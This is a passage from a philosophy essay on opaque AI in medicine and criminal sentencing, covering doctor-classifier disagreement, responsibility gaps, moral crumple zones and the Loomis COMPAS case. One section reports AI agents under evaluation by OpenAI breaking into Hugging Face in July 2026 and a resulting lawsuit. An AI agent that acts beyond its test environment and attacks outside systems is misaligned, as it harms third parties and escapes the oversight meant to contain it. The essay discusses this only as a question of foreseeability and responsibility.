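The last condition is easier to apply to some machines than to others. A classifier that receives only a scan can't have used what the patient said on the phone that morning. The hospital's language model receives the patient's notes, but it is hard to know whether a sentence on page nine affected its recommendation.

### When the doctor and the machine disagree

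A small calculation shows what preemption gets right and what it leaves out. Suppose that half of the shadows on a set of scans are malignant. The machine classifies 90 per cent of them correctly and the doctor 75 per cent, and each is equally accurate on malignant and harmless shadows. Suppose also that their errors are independent, and that the doctor writes down an opinion before seeing the machine's. In 1,000 cases, the expected results are:

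| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 675 | 225 |
| Machine wrong | 75 | 25 |

They agree in 700 cases, either because both are right or because both are wrong, and disagree in the other 300. The probability that the machine is right is therefore

$$\frac{675}{675+25} \approx 0.96 \ \text{ when they agree}, \qquad \frac{225}{225+75} = 0.75 \ \text{ when they disagree}.$$

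A doctor who follows preemption will be 90 per cent confident every time. That figure is correct as an average over all 1,000 cases, but it is too low when the doctor agrees with the machine and too high when the doctor doesn't.

The doctor should still give the machine's answer in every case, because when they disagree, the machine is right three times as often. The track-record argument is therefore sound if all that matters is which answer to give. But doctors also have to decide what to do, and that can depend on how sure they are. Suppose a surgeon will operate only if the probability of cancer is at least 80 per cent. If the machine's answer is "malignant" and the doctor disagrees, the probability is only 75 per cent, so the surgeon should order another test first. A surgeon who disregarded the doctor's opinion would operate.

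The disagreements also help locate mistakes, as they did in the physics test. Of the machine's 100 errors, 75 are among the 300 cases in which the doctor disagrees, so a hospital that sent only those cases to a second specialist could catch up to three-quarters of the errors. The doctor's opinion is useful here even though it is less accurate than the machine's and never changes the answer by itself.

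Lange's four conditions don't quite fit the example of the doctor, who has seen the same scan as the machine, is less reliable than it and knows of no bias. None of the conditions applies, so the list implies that the doctor should simply defer. Lange's general principle, that the output is one reason among others, implies that the doctor should also be less confident. The principle seems a better guide than the list.

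The benefit shrinks if the doctor and the machine tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar scans. Suppose they are both wrong in 60 cases instead of 25, while each remains as accurate as before. The machine is then right about 92 per cent of the time when they agree and 83 per cent when they disagree, so both figures are closer to 90 than before. If the doctor looks at the machine's answer before forming an opinion, their agreement may add almost no evidence that the answer is right.

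The benefit also shrinks as machines improve. If a machine is right 99 per cent of the time, a doctor of the same ability as before who disagrees with it should still be about 97 per cent confident in its answer. Preemption is then nearly correct and much simpler to follow.

### Knowing when to overrule the machine

So far the doctor has been able to tell cases apart only by whether the machine agrees. An explanation could also reveal a group for whom the machine is less reliable, like the patients with metal implants. Suppose it shows that the machine depends heavily on how a shadow has changed since an earlier scan, and 200 of the 1,000 patients have no earlier scan. Tests then show that the machine is correct for 780 of the 800 patients with an earlier scan but only 120 of the 200 without one. Its overall accuracy is still 90 per cent.

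If the doctor is 75 per cent accurate in both groups, the doctor should now overrule the machine whenever they disagree about a patient without an earlier scan, because the doctor is right in two-thirds of those disagreements. Using the doctor's answers for these 200 patients and the machine's for the others gives 150 + 780 = 930 correct answers, more than either would get alone.

The explanation had to be right about the earlier scans. If it had only made the doctor more comfortable with the machine's answers, as explanations did in several experiments, it would have improved nothing.

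A preemptionist can accept most of this. Preemption was meant to apply only where the authority is better, and evidence that the machine is unreliable for a certain group is about whether the authority is better, not about whether a particular shadow is malignant. A preemptionist will find it harder to explain why the doctor's disagreement in an ordinary case should make anyone less sure. The doctor disagrees because of what the scan looks like, which is the kind of reason the doctor was supposed to set aside.

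### Why teams often do worse than the machine

Experiments often contradict these calculations, which suggest that doctors and machines together should do at least as well as the machine alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of more than 100 studies of people working with AI. People helped by AI frequently did better than people working alone, but on average the teams did not beat the better of their two members. They did significantly worse than the better member on prediction tasks, while the average effect was positive on creative tasks, such as making images or writing text. Showing people explanations or the machine's confidence did not reliably help.

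The doctor in the first example could easily produce this pattern. Suppose the doctor overrules the machine in 100 of the 300 disagreements, chosen with no sense of which ones the machine has got wrong. On average, this replaces 75 correct answers with wrong ones and corrects only 25 errors. The team's accuracy is then

$$\frac{900 - 75 + 25}{1000} = 85\%.$$

The doctor does ten percentage points better with the machine, and the machine does five points worse under the doctor's supervision. Both parts of the finding can therefore be true of the same hospital. The meta-analysis doesn't show that this is why teams fell short. Ferrario and colleagues also mention that people may misjudge their own ability, that teams may have difficulty coordinating, and that people and machines may repeat each other's errors.

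Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a machine together make fewer errors than either would alone. Some teams do achieve this, and Ferrario and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which teams outperformed the AI system. The averages in the meta-analysis cover many kinds of task and ways of working together, so they aren't enough to decide whether a particular hospital should keep its radiologists involved. But they are evidence against assuming that adding a person will improve on a good machine's accuracy.

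Drawing on computational reliabilism, Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity should count as one sign of reliability among others. They treat a doctor and a machine working together in a fixed way as a single process, and hold that a patient is justified in accepting the diagnosis if that process is reliable. A history of complementarity supports this justification because it is evidence that the doctor or the machine would have been less reliable alone.

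Complementarity doesn't make a team reliable, because it only means that the team does better than either member alone. If a doctor and a machine are each right 55 per cent of the time and reach 60 per cent together, they meet that standard but are still too unreliable for patients to depend on. A team can also do better overall while doing worse than the machine for some group of patients. And a hospital can know that a team achieved complementarity only after it learns the right answers, so the doctor can't use that record to decide whether to overrule the machine about the next patient. Ferrario and colleagues also want hospitals to consider the work involved, because a tiny gain may not be worth it if doctors have to spend hours monitoring the machine.

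Complementarity is not necessary either. Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a perfect machine, which nobody can improve on, and call such cases degenerate, but an imperfect machine can also be impossible to improve on. If a machine is right 90 per cent of the time, a doctor is right 75 per cent of the time, and there is no way to tell which cases are hard for the machine, no rule for combining their yes-or-no answers can be right more than 90 per cent of the time. This situation will probably become more common as machines improve, and a lack of complementarity will then be weak evidence of whether patients can rely on the diagnosis.

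To find out whether its radiologists are correcting the classifier's mistakes or adding their own, a hospital has to record the radiologist's first opinion, the classifier's output, the final diagnosis and what turned out to be true. If it keeps only the last two, it can calculate only how often the final diagnosis is right.

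## Who is responsible when an unexplained conclusion does harm?

When a patient comes to harm, those records can show whether the mistake began with the radiologist or the classifier, but not who should answer for it. We usually blame people only if they had control over what happened and knew what they were doing. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) traces both conditions to Aristotle. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects a drug from a mislabelled bottle lacks knowledge, so we normally excuse both. Everyone who makes or uses an opaque machine seems to have the same excuses.

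### Understanding that comes too late

By 1960, programs that learned to play draughts could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that such automation deprives designers and operators of "an effective understanding" of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine, but machines work much faster than people, so criticism may come long after it could have changed anything.

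An opaque machine is harder to control because its operator knows less about when to intervene. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because the body no longer senses its own position. A switch that stops a machine is likewise little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A radiologist is always free to reject a classifier's output, but this prevents harm only if the radiologist can tell which outputs are wrong.

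Opacity also weakens knowledge more directly. Coeckelbergh points out that Aristotle counts not knowing one's instrument as a kind of ignorance. A judge who relies on a risk score without knowing how the system produced it is, in this sense, ignorant of what they are doing, and the developers may not know either. But such ignorance can't excuse everyone who uses a tool they don't understand, or it would excuse the nurse with the calculator. It matters more whether they knew enough to expect the harm.

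Wiener wrote that if people can't step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want. On this view, people still have a duty to take care, but they must meet it before the machine starts.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, reached a bleaker conclusion. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions divide responsibility between maker and user. If someone burns down their house with a candle that works normally, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argues that learning machines upset this division. His argument runs roughly as follows:

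1. We can justly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among different actions.
2. A machine that learns during use can change the rules it acts on, so nobody fixes those rules in advance.
3. Its maker and its operator therefore can't always predict what it will do, or intervene in time.
4. So there are some harms for which we can't justly hold either of them responsible.
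5. Nobody else had enough control over the machine either.
6. Nobody, therefore, is responsible for those harms.

Matthias adds that we can't realistically give up learning machines, because simpler programs can't handle tasks like medical diagnosis or traffic control. In one of his examples, a robotic pet dog learns on its own to gallop because this saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it to.

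The second premise doesn't fit the hospital's classifier, whose weights stay the same between updates. The third may still hold, since nobody can predict which scans the classifier will get wrong. But the step from the third premise to the fourth is weak, because people who can't predict a particular error may still know that there will be errors, and roughly how many.

Matthias gives another example of this, a program that researchers built to find lung cancer in biopsy samples, for places with no senior pathologist. They designed it to miss very few cancers, even though this meant more false alarms. Suppose they had tested two settings on 1,000 samples. One missed 2 cancers and raised 90 false alarms, and the other missed 10 and raised 18. By choosing the first setting, they would accept 72 more false alarms to find 8 more cancers. They wouldn't know which people would wrongly be told they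 have cancer, but they would know about how many, and they would have chosen that number. The choice may well be right, but they would have to defend it by arguing that the risk was worth taking, which others could dispute. They couldn't say they were ignorant of the risk.

Matthias replies that a statistical fact doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help settle who is responsible. Yet people often have to answer for risks they know only as rates. A brewery that knows one bottle in 10,000 contains broken glass can't predict which customer will swallow some, but nobody would accept this as an excuse. Matthias's argument is stronger when nobody had thought of that kind of harm, as with the galloping dog.

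### Four kinds of responsibility

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that Matthias considers only blame. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility and argue that AI can create a gap in each:

- *Culpability* means deserving blame. After a self-driving car crashes, the driver, the carmaker, the software company and the regulator may each have a fair excuse.
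- *Moral accountability* is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others. A doctor who relied on an opaque machine may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
- *Public accountability* is the corresponding duty of officials to the public. If an agency buys its software from a private company, citizens may never find out who made the important choices.
- *Active responsibility* is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. A manager at a technology company may sincerely believe that it is someone else's job to worry about what the product does to people.

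None of these gaps is entirely new. In a large organisation, many people each contribute a little to a decision, so it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Opaque machines make it worse by adding steps that none of those people can follow.

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. Some lawyers propose compensating the victims of AI accidents without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. A patient with a punctured lung would then receive money, but perhaps no explanation, and nobody would have to make the next patient safer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that explainable machines are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing the gaps. An explanation that arrives a month after the biopsy doesn't mean that anyone could have prevented the injury. A military commander who uses a weapon knowing it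 is unpredictable can be to blame for the civilians it kills, even if nobody ever explains why it fired.

### The person who is owed an answer

Most of this debate is about the people we might blame, but Coeckelbergh also considers the person harmed. That person can reasonably ask why the decision was made, and someone should be able to reply. The duty and ability to give those affected the reasons for a decision is called answerability. Coeckelbergh thinks only humans can fulfil it, and that technical explanations of a machine matter mainly because they help people give their own answers. A doctor doesn't have to describe everything that led to a diagnosis, only what the patient wants and needs to know.

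Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, explains how someone can owe an answer without deserving blame. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver should still apologise to the family and explain what happened. But according to the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it owes no explanation, because nobody has a duty to guard against breaking vases behind doors, whereas drivers do have a duty to guard against hitting people.

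Doctors have a professional duty to protect their patients, and a doctor who relies on a machine helps to cause the result. Kiener argues that the doctor must therefore answer even for a machine error that nobody could have detected. Giubilini points out that the doctor may have a good answer, for example that the machine makes fewer mistakes than the doctor does.

That answer explains to the patient why the doctor relied on the machine, but not why the machine was wrong. It is enough to judge whether the doctor behaved reasonably. Coeckelbergh would probably want more, because he thinks that people who can't say how a system reached its advice don't fully know what they are doing when they act on it. None of this settles what patients have a right to hear.

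### Blaming the nearest person

People may also blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them, and found that responsibility can fall on someone who had little control over the machine. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column about this research, gives as examples the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane, and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

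The Uber car was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Coeckelbergh lists others who might share the responsibility, including the software developers, the carmaker, Uber and the state that allowed the tests. Elish chose famous accidents, so her cases show that misplaced blame happens but not how often. An operator in a crumple zone also has some control, even if only a little, and so may still be partly at fault.

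Hospitals could easily create crumple zones. Suppose a hospital requires a radiologist to approve every output of the classifier and allows 30 seconds for each. The hospital can then blame the radiologist for a missed mistake, even though 30 seconds may be too short to catch it.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons faced a similar problem, since a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is involved in an attack but hardly controls it. They demanded "meaningful human control" instead, without saying exactly what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions:

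- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- *Tracing*: people can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use who properly understands it. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci spell this out, that person must know what the system can and can't do, and must realise that others may hold them to account for it.

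"System" here includes the people as well as the machine. A hospital would fail the tracking condition if a high score automatically booked a biopsy for a patient who had refused one. The classifier doesn't have to take the refusal into account, as long as a nurse can cancel the appointment. Even with a radiologist formally named as responsible for mistakes, the hospital would fail the tracing condition if that radiologist didn't know that metal implants make the classifier less reliable, and the engineer who did know had no role in the clinic.

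These conditions mainly guide the design of a system, but they also help in working out who is responsible after an accident. If nobody met the tracing condition, the obvious person to question is whoever decided to use the machine anyway.

### The choice to use an opaque machine

Many sceptics about the responsibility gap start with the decision to use the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* cites several writers, including Moor, who hold that people who put a computer to work remain responsible for that choice and can reverse it. If a hospital says in its defence that it couldn't have known how its classifier would behave, it admits that it used the classifier on patients without knowing how it would behave.

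This reply is strong if the hospital skipped the tests or had a safer option. It is weaker if going without the machine would also have hurt people, as it might in a rural clinic with no pathologist. Such a clinic is responsible for choosing the machine, but if it chose rightly, it doesn't deserve blame for every error that follows.

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, applies the argument to the people who build and run computer systems. Somebody decided that the system was fit for its purpose, so we can ask what the purpose was, what the designers assumed and how they tested it. Kroll's example is a lending program that could learn that well-dressed people tend to repay their loans. Good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and anyone can wear them to an interview, so we can see the fault without tracing the program's calculations. Developers who apply a learning program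 to data without such checks have chosen to make it inscrutable, and Kroll calls the use of inadequate technology "malpractice". We don't expect doctors to foresee every outcome either, but we punish those who fall below a proper standard of care.

Kroll's argument doesn't require anyone to predict a particular output, so it avoids the main difficulty that Matthias raised. But it is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because the company that sells one may never have decided that it was fit for choosing cancer treatments. The hospital gave it that purpose, and so took on the duty to test it, but only the company knows how it trained the model. The hospital could address this by refusing to buy the model unless the company shares what it knows.

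Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. According to Giubilini, Tigard argues that human decisions are often opaque too. A doctor may be unaware of her own bias, and we still expect her to answer for her decisions. Someone who relies on AI helps cause the result, and should have considered the machine's opacity before using it. On this view, our existing practice of asking people for an explanation and then accepting or rejecting it already covers such cases, and when we accept a good excuse, it has worked as it should.

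Tigard and Matthias disagree less than their titles suggest. Matthias mainly asks whether anyone deserves blame, while Tigard, in defending existing practices, mainly asks whether anyone can be called on to answer. When a patient is injured, it may be that nobody deserves blame but the doctor still owes an explanation. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, similarly argue that the dispute corresponds to much older ones about what responsibility is.

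A more serious difficulty for the sceptics is that existing practices rely on agreed standards of care. Simpson and Müller argued in 2016 that society already accepts that a bridge may collapse without anyone being to blame, provided the engineers took all reasonable precautions, and that we can treat AI the same way. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people are still arguing about what counts as a reasonable precaution for AI. They also warn against leaving the answer to engineers, who may honestly believe they did enough when the public would disagree. This is a good objection, but it shows only that we lack standards, which people can write, and not that there will never be anyone to hold responsible.

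Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, and leaving such a choice to a machine could spare a person the burden of making it. That may be kind to a doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients, but the family of the patient who didn't get the ventilator could still ask who chose the machine's rule.

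### How much did anyone have to foresee?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The lawsuit is still under way, and it depends partly on what OpenAI should have expected.

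Whether the agents' conduct was foreseeable depends on how precisely we describe it. It is much harder to predict an attack on one particular company than to predict that capable agents might do some damage outside a test. Matthias's argument works only if the precise description is the right one. His critics need only the general one, which seems fairer in most cases, since the owner of a vicious dog doesn't have to know whom it will bite. But a description that is too general makes everything foreseeable, because everyone knows that machines sometimes go wrong. A useful test is whether someone could have worked out from the description which precaution to take. Whatever OpenAI could have foreseen in July, no developer of similar agents can now claim that it was unforeseeable if something like it happens again.

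### When to hand a decision over

Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that, other things being equal, someone deciding whether to use an opaque machine should decide against it. They write mainly about soldiers but think the advice applies in medicine too. The main exception rests on the idea that a person's capacity for judgment is limited and declines with tiredness and stress. A commander may be able to handle every decision now but foresee that she won't cope if the enemy opens another front. If no subordinate or more predictable machine can help, she may hand some tasks to an opaque system, within limits that reflect how well she understands it.

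On their account, a machine can take over the work of a human role but not the responsibility. That responsibility "may be redistributed, but it is never eliminated". Commanders also answer for the people below them, and should not give opaque systems to anyone who lacks the judgment to use them well.

This describes responsible use more clearly than a rule that a human must always be involved. But it relies on people assessing their own judgment, which tired people often do badly. Wood and Rebera also say that someone who has delegated tasks should end the day with almost no capacity for judgment left, or else they delegated too much. This would be dangerous in a hospital, because a doctor with nothing in reserve can't cope with an emergency at the end of a shift. The advice also fits poorly when the machine is more accurate than the person. Wood and Rebera allow people to use an opaque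 system that clearly improves outcomes, and a radiologist with such a classifier should use it even when fully rested.

### Two doctors with the same evidence

Suppose Dr Ames and Dr Bell use a classifier that, as in the earlier calculation, is right three times out of four when it disagrees with a doctor. Each has a patient with a shadow that looks harmless to the doctor but that the classifier marks as malignant, so each patient has a 75 per cent chance of cancer.

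Dr Ames follows the classifier and orders a biopsy. The needle punctures the patient's lung, and the shadow turns out to be harmless. Dr Bell overrules the classifier and sends the other patient home. That patient's shadow is cancer, and by the time anyone finds out, it is too late to operate.

Both doctors had seen the scan and the classifier's output, and they knew how often the classifier had been right in such disagreements. Neither could have known that their choice would harm their patient. Among 100 patients like these, always following the classifier would lead to 25 needless biopsies, and always overruling it would lead to 75 missed cancers. Unless a needless biopsy is more than three times as bad as a missed cancer, Dr Ames made the better choice and had bad luck. Dr Bell's choice would have been the worse one even if the shadow had been harmless.

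Both doctors owe their patients an answer, but Dr Bell's may sound better. Dr Bell can describe the smooth edge of the shadow and explain why it looked harmless. Dr Ames also thought it looked harmless, and can say only that the classifier disagreed and is usually right. Someone who expects the answer to be about the shadow could easily blame the wrong doctor. Each doctor should also have to explain why they did or didn't rely on the classifier, and Dr Bell has little to say about that.

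Who deserves blame depends on what people knew. Suppose Dr Ames's patient has a metal implant, and the classifier is often wrong about such patients. If the hospital had warned its staff, Dr Ames should have remembered the warning. If managers knew and told nobody, they are at fault. If the manufacturer sold the classifier for use on all patients without testing it on any with implants, Kroll's charge of malpractice applies to the manufacturer. And if the implant was of a new type that nobody could have tested, perhaps nobody deserves blame, though the hospital still has to explain the injury and treat it.

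Dr Bell could also have had a good reason to overrule the classifier. Suppose the patient had brought a five-year-old scan from another hospital that showed the same shadow, and it had not changed since. The classifier never received that scan. Dr Bell would still have been wrong about the cancer, but could reasonably have thought that the old scan outweighed the classifier's record.

The law may not follow these distinctions closely. Giubilini describes the Bolam test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical professionals would accept what the doctor did. As long as few radiologists use classifiers, the test might favour Dr Bell. Once most of them follow the classifier, it might protect Dr Ames and leave Dr Bell liable, even if Dr Bell had the old scan. Doctors who fear lawsuits would then have a reason to stop disagreeing with the machine, and the hospital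 would lose one of its best ways of finding the machine's mistakes.

Neither doctor can answer every question the injured patients might ask. Dr Ames didn't choose the scans that trained the classifier, set the score at which it marks a shadow as malignant, or decide that its test results were good enough. If the hospital refers every complaint to the doctor who signed the form, the patients will never hear from the people who made those decisions.

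## Are people owed reasons for decisions made about them?

Dr Ames's patient can ask for reasons because something plainly went wrong. Someone refused a loan or sent to prison often can't tell whether anything went wrong, and may need the reasons to find out. In 2016 a US court had to decide whether a judge may consider a risk score when neither the judge nor the defendant knows how a program calculated it.

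### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge ordered a background report, which included a score from COMPAS, the commercial tool that Rudin compared with three simple rules.

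The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) explains that COMPAS compares an offender with data on similar people. It rates, from one to ten, the risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending at all and of violence. Loomis scored high on all three. The background report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis's sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

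Loomis could see the three bars and a list of 21 questions with the answers recorded for him, including 12 earlier arrests. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, would not disclose how the program weighed the answers or turned them into scores, which it considered a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he couldn't check whether the scores were accurate. He also objected that the scores described a group rather than him and took his sex into account.

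*SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (Wisconsin State Public Defender, 2016) reports that Loomis lost 7–0 and that the tool's developer said he had not designed it for sentencing. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers on the list and use other evidence to dispute the scores. However, it prohibited judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and from letting a score settle whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any background report with a COMPAS score must also warn judges that the method is secret, that some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

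The US Supreme Court declined to hear *Loomis v. Wisconsin* in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law-journal article, argues that the Wisconsin court failed to protect defendants' rights.

### What an explanation would have changed

An explanation of the score would probably not have changed the sentence. The sentencing judge later said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged that sentence if nobody had mentioned the tool. But people can be wrong about what influenced them, and there was no record of what this judge would have decided before seeing the score. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. Without such a record, it is hard to tell which a judge has done.

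The lawyers also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said the program counted being male as a risk factor. The state said the program assessed men and women the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The court accepted the use of gender because it made the scores more accurate, but nobody in the courtroom could say exactly how COMPAS used it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. They had also turned down Northpointe's request to submit a brief about it.

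Loomis could check the count of 12 arrests, but without knowing the weights he had no way to find out which mistakes were worth contesting. Suppose one of the arrests was a clerical error. If the program stops counting at ten, correcting the error changes nothing, but if every arrest adds to the score, the correction might move him down the scale.

An explanation might also have made the judge less impressed by the score. The judge said the score reinforced a view already formed from Loomis's record and the nature of the offences. But according to Northpointe's guide, the scores depend largely on criminal history, and to that extent the judge was counting the same history twice. Nobody could tell how much of the score was new evidence without knowing how the program weighed the answers.

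Northpointe could have answered all these questions, because it knew its own method. There is also little sign that predicting new arrests requires a method too complicated for a court to follow. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model that used only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests did as well as COMPAS. Loomis therefore had a complaint about secrecy, against the company that withheld its method and the courts that allowed it to.

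A defendant scored by a large neural network would have a different complaint, since disclosure would not make the network understandable. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, calls hiding an algorithm a political choice. But when nobody understands the network, nobody is withholding its reasons, so the defendant has to object to the decision to use it in court. A company can also hide a network that nobody understands, and then a court has to order disclosure to learn which complaint the defendant has.

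### Knowing the rules and challenging mistakes

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) makes the most detailed case that people have a right to reasons. One of its examples is Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C., whose colleagues lost their jobs on the basis of a model that rated teachers. They couldn't find anyone to explain the ratings. Bax asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

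Vredenburgh argues that a right must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat. It must do so better than the alternatives would, and without imposing a burden that anyone could reasonably refuse. For a right to reasons, that interest is what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, adapting one's conduct to them and challenging mistakes. This interest matters most in institutions that have power over people and that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts and welfare offices.

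Someone who plans to apply for a loan needs to know what makes people likely to repay and which of these factors the bank considers, while someone who wants to contest a refusal needs to know the bank's rule and why the bank thinks it is a good one. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, was qualified for all of them and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. If they learned that they had scored "red", they would not know what the test was supposed to measure or whether it was relevant to the job.

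A machine that never makes a mistake can still make this kind of planning impossible. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that reliable and fair algorithms can undermine people's autonomy by hiding from them how to change the outcome. For example, a bank might, three years in a row, correctly refuse an applicant who doesn't know that paying off one small debt would have qualified them in the first year.

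Knowing the general rule behind a decision is often enough, and Vredenburgh doesn't ask for an account of every calculation. For example, Australia's Robodebt system, which sent people notices to repay welfare benefits, spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, the system would treat their income as $1,000 in every fortnight and calculate that they had claimed too much. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could see why their notices were wrong without knowing anything more about how the system had handled their own cases.

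A neural network is harder to explain than Robodebt's simple rule, so Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model that imitates the network and explaining that model's rules. The state or the company should also provide free experts, like the caseworkers who used to tell welfare claimants in Indiana which signature they had forgotten. The weak point of this proposal is that the imitation can differ from the original in some cases, which is also why LIME can mislead. Suppose the simpler model correctly identifies what 90 out of 100 refused applicants would have to change to get a loan. The other ten may spend a year paying off debts on its advice and be refused again. An expert who talks to many applicants might eventually notice the pattern, but not in time to help the first ten.

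Vredenburgh accepts that some opaque procedures can't be made acceptable in this way. If the stakes are high and a decision harms people or denies them something they are entitled to, they must have had the chance to understand how to comply with the rules. A neural network that decided who went to prison would be hard to defend by that standard.

### Reasons owed to the public

Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, holds that even if Loomis had accepted his score without question, other citizens would still have had a complaint. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's lives without their being able to do the same in return. For that power to be legitimate, the powerful must use it wisely, follow proper procedures and have a right to it, which in Lazar's view comes from the people who authorise them. If those people can't find out whether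 the powerful are following the rules, their authorisation means little.

Suppose a town uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter wardens at random, notifies each of them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up a wrapper that somebody else dropped. The warden was properly selected but can't prove it, and Lazar thinks you have been given no reason to obey. The town failed to create an authority because it appointed the wardens in secret.

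On this view, the state owes explanations mainly to the political community, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow. It can usually explain a system as a whole instead of every decision. It can also give sensitive details only to elected representatives, as an army might when it uses AI against an enemy. For a risk score, people would need to know which rule the program applies, what data its makers used, whether a trivial change in someone's file would greatly change the result, and who authorised the makers to make these choices. Lazar notes that the head of Northpointe could affect bail decisions in dozens of places by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Before such tools, no single person could do that without going through legislatures or courts.

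Juries are an awkward case for this argument. In American and British criminal trials they normally give no reasons for their verdicts, and few people think this makes every conviction illegitimate. Lazar could reply that the public knows how courts select jurors, what evidence they heard and how a defendant can appeal. That is a good reply, but a state could publish similar facts about a neural network, including who chose it, what data it learned from and how often it is wrong about different groups, and still nobody would know why it gave Loomis a high score. The argument therefore supports open procedures more strongly than a right to reasons in each case.

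### A decision from a person

Christine Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* is about high-stakes decisions in relationships that already carry duties, such as those between judge and defendant or doctor and patient. Susienka argues that when a judge sends someone to prison for life, that person deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it will mean for them and takes responsibility for it. A machine can't do either, and Susienka thinks no explanation can make up for that. Even if human experts would have reached the same conclusion, leaving the decision to a machine denies the defendant what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people are entitled to simply as human moral agents.

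The people who hand over the decision also lose something. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to a person in court may start to wonder whether the law is right. Susienka fears that judges and citizens who leave such decisions to machines will stop asking that question and no longer feel responsible for their society.

This argument is about who decides, so even a machine that could explain itself perfectly would not satisfy it. Loomis seems to have received most of what Susienka asks for, since a judge heard both sides, reached a decision and announced it to him. But Susienka doubts that a judge's formal approval is enough when judges are under pressure to agree with the machine. A judge who only read out the three bars would not be taking responsibility for the decision.

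Susienka also says that people deserve a judgment about their own case, not a report about people like them, because probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". That goes too far, since a surgeon who says that 2 per cent of patients die from an operation has told the next patient something important. A judge's hunch that someone will reoffend also comes from experience of earlier defendants. A defendant can fairly ask the judge to look for facts about them that the comparison leaves out, such as a new job or a sick child at home.

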